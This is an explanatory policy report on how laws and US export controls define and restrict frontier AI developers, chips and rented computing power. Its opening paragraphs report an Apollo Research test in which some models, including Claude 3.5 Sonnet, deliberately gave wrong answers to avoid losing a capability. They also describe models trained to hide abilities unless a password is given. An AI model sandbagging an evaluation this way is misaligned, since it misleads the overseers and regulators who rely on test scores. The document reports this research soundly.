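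Models may also score below their ability when tested. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave several models an arithmetic test along with documents indicating that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Some of them, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave wrong answers on purpose. The situation was artificial, and the result doesn't show that a model would hide an ability to make weapons. But a regulator can't assume that a low score means low ability.

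A developer could also hide an ability deliberately. Researchers have trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, and found that a little further training often brings the ability back. Testers looking for hidden abilities therefore need access to fine-tune the model, not just chat with it. An American laboratory might agree to that under a domestic law, but a Chinese laboratory would have little reason to give American officials such access.

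Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan raise a different objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US policy institute. They argue that if a company comes under regulation by finding a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to look for one. This would be especially harmful now, when the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. Using compute as a first filter reduces this problem, because developers then have to test every model above the threshold, whatever they expect to find. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) favours combining a compute threshold with capability tests in this way.

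### Capabilities before and during training

Even a perfect capability test would come too late for some export controls. An official can test a finished model before its developer releases it or sends the weights abroad, but chips are sold before the model exists. If a laboratory in Shenzhen orders chips in January, starts training in June and has a CB-2 model by December, the official reviewing the order has nothing to test, and the seller can't take the chips back once the model is finished.

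Supporters of capability tests can reply that developers can predict some of a model's abilities before training it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Caputo (2025) describes how regulators could use similar extrapolations to predict roughly what kind of advance a planned run would produce. He also sees growing evidence that larger pre-training runs are ceasing to drive progress, which would make these predictions less reliable. OpenAI also said that some of GPT-4's abilities remained hard to predict. A forecast of dangerous abilities would also need results from the developer's own smaller models, which an exporter doesn't have.

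Developers can also test a model during training, for example each time the compute used so far doubles. This narrows the gap for anyone who can still stop the run, such as the developer or a company renting it the chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such tests would make a good legal trigger, because a model's abilities are hardest to establish while training is still changing them. A model may also look harmless after pre-training and then acquire a dangerous skill during reinforcement learning.

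A drafter could instead use a finished model as evidence about its developer. If a laboratory has released a model that meets CB-1, BIS could require a licence for that laboratory's next order of chips. The rule would apply too late for the first dangerous model but before the second. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, though they advise caution while experts disagree about how to identify them.

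### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, whatever models they are training. They compare AI developers with drug makers and banks. US law regulates drugs largely product by product, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does after it leaves the factory. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank, since it keeps changing its models and the systems around them.

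A rule that applied to one model at a time would miss some of the risks of frontier AI development, because they don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. Or it might own a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model that has it, and a user could combine them.

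If regulators target the company, they also don't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A developer could report regularly on dangerous capabilities in everything it was training or running, and separately before any major decision likely to increase them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. A spending test would spare small companies, and they expect it to need revising less often than a test based on models.

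But their definition of covered research includes an "express or foreseeable aim" of reaching reasoning comparable to or better than typical human cognition. That brings back some of the difficulty of defining AGI by purpose. The word "foreseeable" makes it harder for a company to avoid being covered by describing its goals differently, but accountants would still have to decide which salaries and chips served that aim.

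They answer two objections. One is that a company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, evasion would be obvious. This reply is strong for American companies, because a court can order them to produce their accounts, but weaker for an export control on a private company in China.

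Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the leaders. They admit they have no very good answer to that, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They still expect the leading companies to pose distinctive risks that justify separate rules.

### Revenue, spending, chips and ownership

Most current laws and bills combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue figure was $100 million until legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of $100 million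 in computing costs, but dropped it when it adopted California's wording.

A federal draft bill with a lower compute threshold became public in October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a $500 million revenue test. The draft had no sponsor or bill number. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in the company's framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The framework covers developers above 10²⁵ operations if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

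Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic soon agreed to revise part of the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 5 November the bill was still one of several competing proposals, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026).

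A rule could define its target by the developer's revenue, which companies already calculate and auditors often check. But revenue measures what a company sells, and a laboratory can train a very capable model before selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up, had raised about $3 billion by mid-2025 without a product on the market. Counting only revenue from AI is also difficult, because a company like Meta earns its money from advertising that AI helps to select, and it is unclear how much of that revenue should count.

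**Research spending** is closer than revenue to the activity a drafter wants to restrict, and it can cover a laboratory with no sales. It works less well across countries, since salaries and electricity cost different amounts, and a government may give a laboratory chips that never appear in its accounts. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers have both revenue and spending thresholds. A "large" developer must have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and over the previous 36 months must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, counting affiliates. For a "very large" developer, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train.

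**Owned computing power.** A Senate bill in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress defined a covered data centre by a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations, presumably per second. That would take about 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Officials can look for a site of that size, but a test based on ownership would not cover a laboratory that rents its chips.

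Export controls, including the November 2026 rule on remote access, already use two tests: where a company is headquartered and where its ultimate parent is. A seller can often check both in public records without knowing anything about AI. But companies can move their headquarters. Manus, a start-up from China that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025. The ultimate-parent test makes it harder for a company to avoid the controls through a foreign subsidiary, though a chain of holding companies can hide who the parent is. Neither test distinguishes a leading AI laboratory from a small firm that uses AI to read X-rays.

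### Four developers

The table applies these tests to four invented companies whose revenue and spending stay constant for three years. The subsidiary's parent is in Hangzhou and has $30 billion in revenue, $4 billion in AI research spending and 150,000 chips at one site.

| Test | Rich American laboratory | American start-up | State-backed laboratory in Beijing | Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group |
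|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model above 10²⁶ operations | No (6 × 10²⁵) | Yes (1.2 × 10²⁶) | Yes (2 × 10²⁶) | No (2 × 10²⁵) |
| Model above 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Over $500 million in annual revenue | Yes ($20 billion) | No ($30 million) | No (none) | Only with its parent's ($40 million alone) |
| Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes ($5 billion) | No ($400 million) | Yes ($2 billion) | Only with its parent's ($300 million alone) |
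| Owns 100,000 chips at one site | Yes (200,000) | No (rents) | Yes (120,000) | Only with its parent's (rents) |
| Headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau | No | No | Yes | No |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent there | No | No | Yes | Yes |

SB 53's strictest duties would apply to none of the four companies, because each fails either the compute or the revenue test. The October draft's two tests would cover the rich American laboratory, and also the Singapore company if its parent's revenue counts. Adding the spending alternative from Anthropic's framework would also cover the laboratory in Beijing.

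The FRONTIER Act would treat the start-up as a large developer because it has earned $90 million and spent $1.2 billion over three years. The Beijing laboratory spends five times as much but has no revenue, so it would have only the basic duties, such as publishing a report on each new model. The laboratory would have had no duties as a frontier developer under the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the bill. Even the lowest tier in that draft required more than $50 million in annual revenue, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

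These domestic rules would have little practical force against a laboratory in Beijing that did no business in the United States. An export control applies to the supplier, so it doesn't need the laboratory's cooperation, but the supplier has to be able to tell whether a sale is covered. A distributor in Malaysia can look up a customer's headquarters and perhaps its parent, but it can't audit the customer's research budget or test its unreleased models. To define the target by spending or capability, BIS would have to investigate developers itself and add them to the Entity List, as it did with Zhipu, and a laboratory could go on buying chips until BIS found it.

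## Restricting the sale of chips

Most American controls on AI restrict fast chips as a substitute for restricting large training runs, because a distributor can check a chip's specification sheet but can't audit its customer's research.

The limits apply to each chip separately. Their effect on training therefore depends on how many permitted chips a laboratory can buy and connect.

### How the rules measure a chip

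The formula for total processing performance (TPP) is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps a second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers usually count each step as two operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion and has a TPP of about 2,370.

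The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Both chips have an area of about 814 square millimetres, so the H100's density is about 19.4 and the H20's is about 2.9. A chip falls under control number 3A090 if it meets any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
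| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

These are the limits as BIS republished them in February 2025. The National Law Review's account of the November 2026 rule describes many changes to the chip controls but none to these numbers. The H100 is far above the limits. The H20's TPP is about 30 below 2,400 and its density is 0.3 below 3.2, so it doesn't meet the criteria in any row.

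Density matters because a designer could otherwise divide a fast chip into several slower ones. Cutting an H100 into four would give each piece a TPP of about 3,950, below 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4, so each piece would need a licence. Cutting it into ten would bring each piece to about 1,580, which is below every limit in the table. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which would make training slower and more expensive.

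The limits are looser for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Such a chip falls outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b if its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, was slightly above that figure, so the company made a slower version for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

The controls also depend on someone stating a chip's speed honestly. A factory works from the designer's files and may not know how fast the finished chip will be. BIS therefore requires factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised can overcome the presumption by vouching for the chip's performance. The 2025 rule also let some factories and packaging companies overcome it by showing that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion), a figure they could estimate from the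 chip's area. In November 2026 BIS removed that option for chips whose designers are located in, or ultimately owned from, certain countries of concern.

### From chips to a training run

The number of chips needed for a training run is

chips = training compute ÷ (speed of one chip × utilisation × time),

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a laboratory wants to complete 10²⁶ operations in 180 days, or about 1.56 × 10⁷ seconds, at 40 percent utilisation. It needs

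10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 1.56 × 10⁷) ≈ 16,300 H100s.

The laboratory would need about 108,600 H20s. At their rated power, they would draw about 43 megawatts, compared with 11 for the H100s, before counting cooling and other equipment. The laboratory would also lose more time to communication between chips and to breakdowns.

That is a serious handicap, but it isn't a ban. In mid-2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s to China that year. A Chinese company that devoted a tenth of them to a single training run could have come close to 10²⁶ operations in six months.

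The H20 is much better at running models than at training them because of its fast memory. To produce each new token, a chip has to read all the model's active weights from memory and do about two operations with each. If a model has 70 billion weights stored in one byte each, the H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, takes 17.5 milliseconds to read them and only about one millisecond to do the calculations. The H100 calculates nearly seven times faster but reads only 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it takes about 21 milliseconds to read the same weights and answers a single user more slowly than the H20.

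The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, because a chip can read the weights once for all of them but must do separate calculations for each. In this example, the H20 reaches the limit of its computing speed at about 18 users and the H100 at about 150. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip must also read stored data about everything earlier in each conversation.

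In 2023, when BIS set the limits on TPP and density, a chip that was good only at inference may have seemed fairly harmless. The growth of reinforcement learning has made such a chip less harmless, because a laboratory could use H20s to generate the model's attempts at problems and keep its faster chips for updating the weights.

### Link speed and the chips designed around it

BIS's first limits, set in October 2022, allowed sales of the H20's predecessors for a different reason. A chip needed a licence only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800, in today's terms, and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed, or interconnect bandwidth, is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters in training because thousands of chips must continually share results, and a chip with slow links spends more time waiting.

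Nvidia made versions of its chips for China with a lower link speed and almost the same calculating speed. It first sold the A800, a version of the A100 with the link speed cut from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. It then made the H800, a version of the H100, also with a link speed of 400. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months, and its engineers wrote software to make up for much of the lost link speed.

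Nvidia had followed the rule, and any company in its position would probably have done the same. Under the BIS rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so a designer had to give up only one kind of performance and chose the one customers could most easily do without.

In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from the definition and adopted the limits on TPP and density. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the density limit was meant to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Under the new definition, the A800 and H800 needed licences. BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond embargoed countries to country groups D:1 and D:4, which included Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia, although applicants there could generally expect approval.

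Some weaker chips went into what Mondaq calls a "gray zone", where exporters had to notify BIS before shipping, so officials could examine a redesigned chip before customers had it. But the H20 was below even the gray zone. Nvidia had reduced its calculating speed enough to restore the fast links, which matched the H100's at 900 gigabytes a second.

### Memory and the H20

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips placed beside the processor in advanced AI chips. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that earlier hardware controls had concentrated on processors. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers memory that can transfer more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area. Exports to China, other embargoed countries and Macau now needed a licence, with an exception for some slower memory.

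This targeted Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which depended on memory from South Korea. However, the new paragraph didn't cover memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function was processing. A Chinese AI company could therefore still buy 96 gigabytes of advanced memory inside an H20, although a Chinese chipmaker needed a licence to buy a stack of it separately.

The government closed that gap on 9 April 2025, when it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or link speed. The Financial Times reported that Intel gave its Chinese customers more exact limits of 1,400 gigabytes a second for memory, 1,100 for links, or 1,700 for the two together. The H20's memory was almost three times as fast as the memory limit. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and supplies that it could no longer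 use.

The limits in the letters matched inference better than TPP did, and a designer couldn't avoid them by giving up one kind of performance, because a chip was covered if it exceeded any one of them. But BIS didn't publish the limits in a regulation, so other companies had to learn them from news reports or from their own letters.

The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, since ECRA forbids charging a fee for a licence application. By then, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip, which they suspected of containing a hidden means of remote control. Nvidia denied this. The company sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter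 that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 policy

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. BIS put this into effect the following month, allowing case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, and that of its nearest competitor, AMD's MI325X, is about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above the limits. Nvidia had asked to sell those too, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

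For training, this was a large concession. An H200 can do the work of nearly seven H20s, so a laboratory that switched to H200s would again need about 16,300 chips for the 10²⁶-operation run.

The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to limit the consequences by placing conditions on the sales. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips were no faster than the application claimed.

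The new policy applied only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan had to pass through the country on its way to China. This also let the US government collect a 25 percent tariff on the chip, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. A tariff on imports is easier to defend legally than a licence fee.

Few chips reached Chinese users in the first half of 2026. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as still negligible in July, though more buyers had received approval. In August, China let in the first chips, for ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but had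 to keep most of them outside the mainland.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping these chips, but gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters, reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to the article, because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

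The estimate for Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales had included all 600,000 chips, each would have cost at most $4,000 on average, a small fraction of the usual price. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the chips as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

The difference greatly affects how much training is possible. At the earlier rate, 10,000 H200s can complete about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 180 days, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American one. In the same time, 600,000 could complete about 37 runs of 10²⁶ operations each. So far the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, appears to have held back more of this computing power than American licensing officers have.

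### Whether to sell

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the revenue pays for research that keeps American designers ahead. They also want Chinese developers to keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, because a company that has done so for years finds it expensive to switch. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the H200 policy on similar grounds, predicting that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", Financial Express reports.

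Opponents reply that China's factories can't yet make enough advanced chips to meet demand, so each imported chip adds to China's training capacity instead of replacing a Chinese one. They also doubt that sales create much dependence, since the Chinese government can reserve part of the market for domestic chipmakers and let companies import only what those chipmakers can't supply.

The events of 2026 support that doubt. Beijing restricted imports even while its companies were short of computing power, and James reports that domestic chips had already taken over much of the market. Supporters of sales can answer that Beijing learned from years of American restrictions not to rely on American suppliers, and that earlier sales might have worked. Even if so, that doesn't help much in deciding whether to sell now.

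The revenue argument is sounder, but its importance depends on whether chipmakers have other customers for the same production. If American buyers are waiting for chips, a sale to China adds little revenue and delays an American order. The sale does add revenue if the chips are an older model that American customers no longer want.

The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, would have addressed the shortage by requiring chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version. Nvidia had opposed it, arguing that its sales abroad did not deprive American customers of chips. The January 2026 policy similarly required exporters to certify that American supply was sufficient. Such a rule protects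 American buyers, but it does not limit what China can train once those buyers have enough chips.

Representative Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would require BIS to notify congressional committees before approving sales of advanced chips to countries of concern, and would give Congress 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by a large majority in January 2026. The procedure resembles the one for major arms sales. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by joint resolution, because the president can veto the resolution. The notice might still have some effect, since officials would have to defend each sale to the committees before the chips left. Critics say the bill would delay ordinary commercial sales and make customers less sure of American suppliers.

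### Limiting the whole machine

The October 2022 rules also required a licence to export certain chips or computers, including many below the 3A090 limits, if the exporter knew they would go into a "supercomputer" in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). In 2023 it extended the requirement to supercomputers in other countries of concern.

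This definition deals with the main weakness of a limit on single chips, which is that a buyer can avoid it just by using more of a slower chip. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so about 1,500 of them make a supercomputer. An H20 can perform about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,500 would also be enough if they fitted into the space. An exporter could therefore have needed a licence for a large order of H20s even when a single H20 needed none.

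The definition suits nuclear laboratories better than AI developers. Physicists who simulate explosions need 64-bit numbers for accuracy, but developers train models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a designer can cut a chip's speed at the higher precisions with little effect on its use for AI. The limit on volume is also a poor fit. BIS presumably included it to separate one dense machine from computers scattered around a building, but developers can now train one model across several connected halls.

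Someone writing this control for AI today would more likely add up the TPP of all the chips and leave out the volume. BIS took this approach in November 2026 for rented computing power, with a limit of 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) calculates that this is about 750 H100s.

Counting the chips still wouldn't show what anyone was doing with them. A company with 16,300 H100s could use them to forecast the weather, choose advertisements for a video app, or train a model that it hoped would become AGI. The chips would have the same TPP and density in each case.

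### Five more countries

A buyer in China can also try to get chips through a country to which they can be exported without a licence. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, in which chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one.

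BIS decides license applications case by case. Besides national security and foreign policy, it considers how effective export controls are in the buyer's country and how well that country's government cooperates with American enforcement. A hospital in Bangkok could therefore have a weaker application if the Thai government falls short on either of the last two. This seems unfair to the hospital, but BIS evidently hopes buyers will press their governments to improve. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system.

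Buyers with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, don't need a licence in the five countries. Instead, the exporter must file a monthly report that identifies the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the final destination. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The distinction has some basis, because BIS can presumably investigate and punish an American parent more easily, but the competitor may well see it as protection for American business.

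The table shows who needs a licence under the new rule. The review policies come from A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the terms for the five countries from the National Law Review, and the exception for the United Arab Emirates from Holland & Knight. The table holds only if no other control applies, such as the one on data centres with Chinese customers.

| Buyer of an advanced AI chip | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews an application |
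|---|---|---|
| Company in China or Macau | Yes | Case by case for some chips up to the H200's class; otherwise a presumption of denial |
| Company in one of the five countries | Yes | Case by case |
| American-owned company in one of the five countries | No, if the exporter files monthly reports | None |
| Company in Country Groups D:1 or D:4 | Usually | Presumption of approval |
| Company in the United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless only preapproved parties take part | Presumption of approval |
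| British company with no foreign parent | Generally no | None |

Smugglers can move to a country that isn't on the list, so the rule allows the Secretary of Commerce to add more countries. Each addition affects every buyer in that country, including universities and banks that have never dealt with China. A licence requirement for shipments doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips that stay where they are, so in the same rule BIS put a separate control on rented computing power.

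## Restricting rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could apparently still rent one in Malaysia, and renting a chip is nearly as good as owning it for training a model.

As the United States tightened its chip controls, demand for the chips fell in China and rose in nearby countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but there was less reason to smuggle them while renting computing power abroad seemed lawful. Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed also diverted Nvidia chips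 to China.

### Computing as a service

The opening came from an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the regulations apply, that BIS issued in January 2009. BIS concluded that a company providing computing power through the cloud was not engaged in an activity subject to the EAR, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Its reason, quoted by WilmerHale, was that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

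A second opinion, in 2011, held that the provider didn't need deemed-export licences for the foreign technicians it employed to maintain its systems, because it was not the exporter of its customers' data. BIS reaffirmed its general position in 2014. It also held that a foreign customer could run a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as the customer couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

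These opinions made sense when most customers rented ordinary servers for routine business, but they became harder to defend once customers were renting the chips BIS was trying to keep from them.

In January 2024 BIS proposed a different approach, under emergency powers instead of export law. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Officials would have learned who was training models on American clouds, and the Commerce Department could then have restricted particular customers or countries. BIS had not finalised the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reporting duty.

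The AI Diffusion Rule restricted renting through its control on model weights. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* explains that the rule presumed some cloud services for Chinese customers would result in an unlicensed export of such weights. BIS removed that obstacle in May 2025 when it announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The article concluded that the owners of lawfully obtained chips could again use them to serve AI developers in China.

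### Who needs a licence now

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or computers containing them, if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. It doesn't require a licence for the rental contract itself. The control applies everywhere outside the United States, with no licence exceptions.

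Suppose a data centre in Finland orders 4,000 H100s. Finland is not a restricted destination, so the seller would ordinarily need no licence, but the seller must now find out who will use the chips. A Singapore company with a parent in Hangzhou will rent 500 of them. A British reseller will rent 400 and resell access to a company in Shanghai. Finnish customers will rent the other 3,100.

**Adding up the computing power.** The total, which BIS calls "aggregate TPP", counts only the computing power that restricted companies can access, not the data centre's whole capacity. The 500 chips come to about 7.9 million TPP and the 400 to about 6.3 million. Each rental is below the limit, but together they exceed it.

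It is not clear whether the rentals count together. WilmerHale describes the limit as a total for all the restricted companies at a data centre, in which case the Finnish order needs a licence. Legal 500 describes a limit on the computing power supplied to "an entity", which could mean each customer separately.

**Linked data centres.** The rule counts computing power across data centres whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between two sites that it runs as one. A digital link between the sites is enough for them to be counted together. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to restricted companies from the rest.

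**Headquarters and ownership.** The control uses the same headquarters and ultimate-parent test as the rules on buying chips, so it covers the company in Singapore, whose parent is in Hangzhou. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Country Group D:5, including Russia and Iran but also Haiti and Zimbabwe.

**Indirect access.** The British reseller's chips count because they serve a company in Shanghai. According to BIS's explanation, quoted by Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. A French start-up that rents 1,000 H100s in Finland and sells its model to a bank in Beijing could therefore create a licence requirement, although the bank never uses the chips. If the start-up published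 its weights instead, Chinese companies could download them, and it is unclear whether BIS would count that as "providing" a model.

**Changes after delivery.** If the Finnish data centre opens with only Finnish customers and later rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand and took no part in the original export. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the buyer of this requirement in writing. A supplier can't avoid the control by putting the chips into a foreign-made server, even if they make up only a small part of its value.

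To show that it didn't know of a restricted use, the seller must find out how the data centre screens its customers. The screening must cover direct or indirect "ownership or control" by people or companies in the restricted countries. This looks broader than the ultimate-parent test, because a Chinese investor might control a company without being its parent. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre won't answer, the seller is presumed to know of a restricted use until it resolves the doubt.

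### The deadline and the review of applications

Data centres that were already supplying "significant" computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Applying by then isn't enough, so whether an operator meets the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS decides. The rule doesn't define "significant" here, but A&O Shearman think it reasonable to assume that the 12-million limit applies.

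An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". BIS can impose these even where it can't prove a violation. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) reports that in May 2025 BIS warned foreign companies that it might add them to the Entity List for training models that could support weapons programmes or military intelligence in embargoed countries, whether or not they had broken a rule. A listed data centre would have trouble buying its next generation of chips, which may worry its owner more than a fine.

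BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on most direct sales. For example, it would probably refuse a licence to sell Nvidia's newest chips to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, but it might approve a data centre's application to rent the same chips to that company. BIS may have wanted to leave room for harmless customers, such as a Chinese carmaker with a large European business. But the more licences it grants, the more companies will again be able to use renting to get around the restrictions on buying.

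### The exemption for recommender systems

Chinese internet companies presumably devote much of the computing power they use abroad to choosing which video or product a customer sees next. BIS decided that this use doesn't threaten national security in the way other uses do, and exempted "commercial recommender systems" from the control.

The exemption covers only computing power used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things that already exist, so a system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify. The supplier's report to BIS must include the customer's identity, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier has carried out.

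Most of the definition's effect comes from the word "exclusively". A video app needs more computing power in the evening than at four in the morning. A company that used the idle chips at night to train a chatbot would lose the exemption for all of them. It might also lose the exemption by adding a feature that writes a one-sentence reason for each suggestion, since that is new text. The company has a strong commercial reason to do both, and a data centre's operator can't easily detect either from outside.

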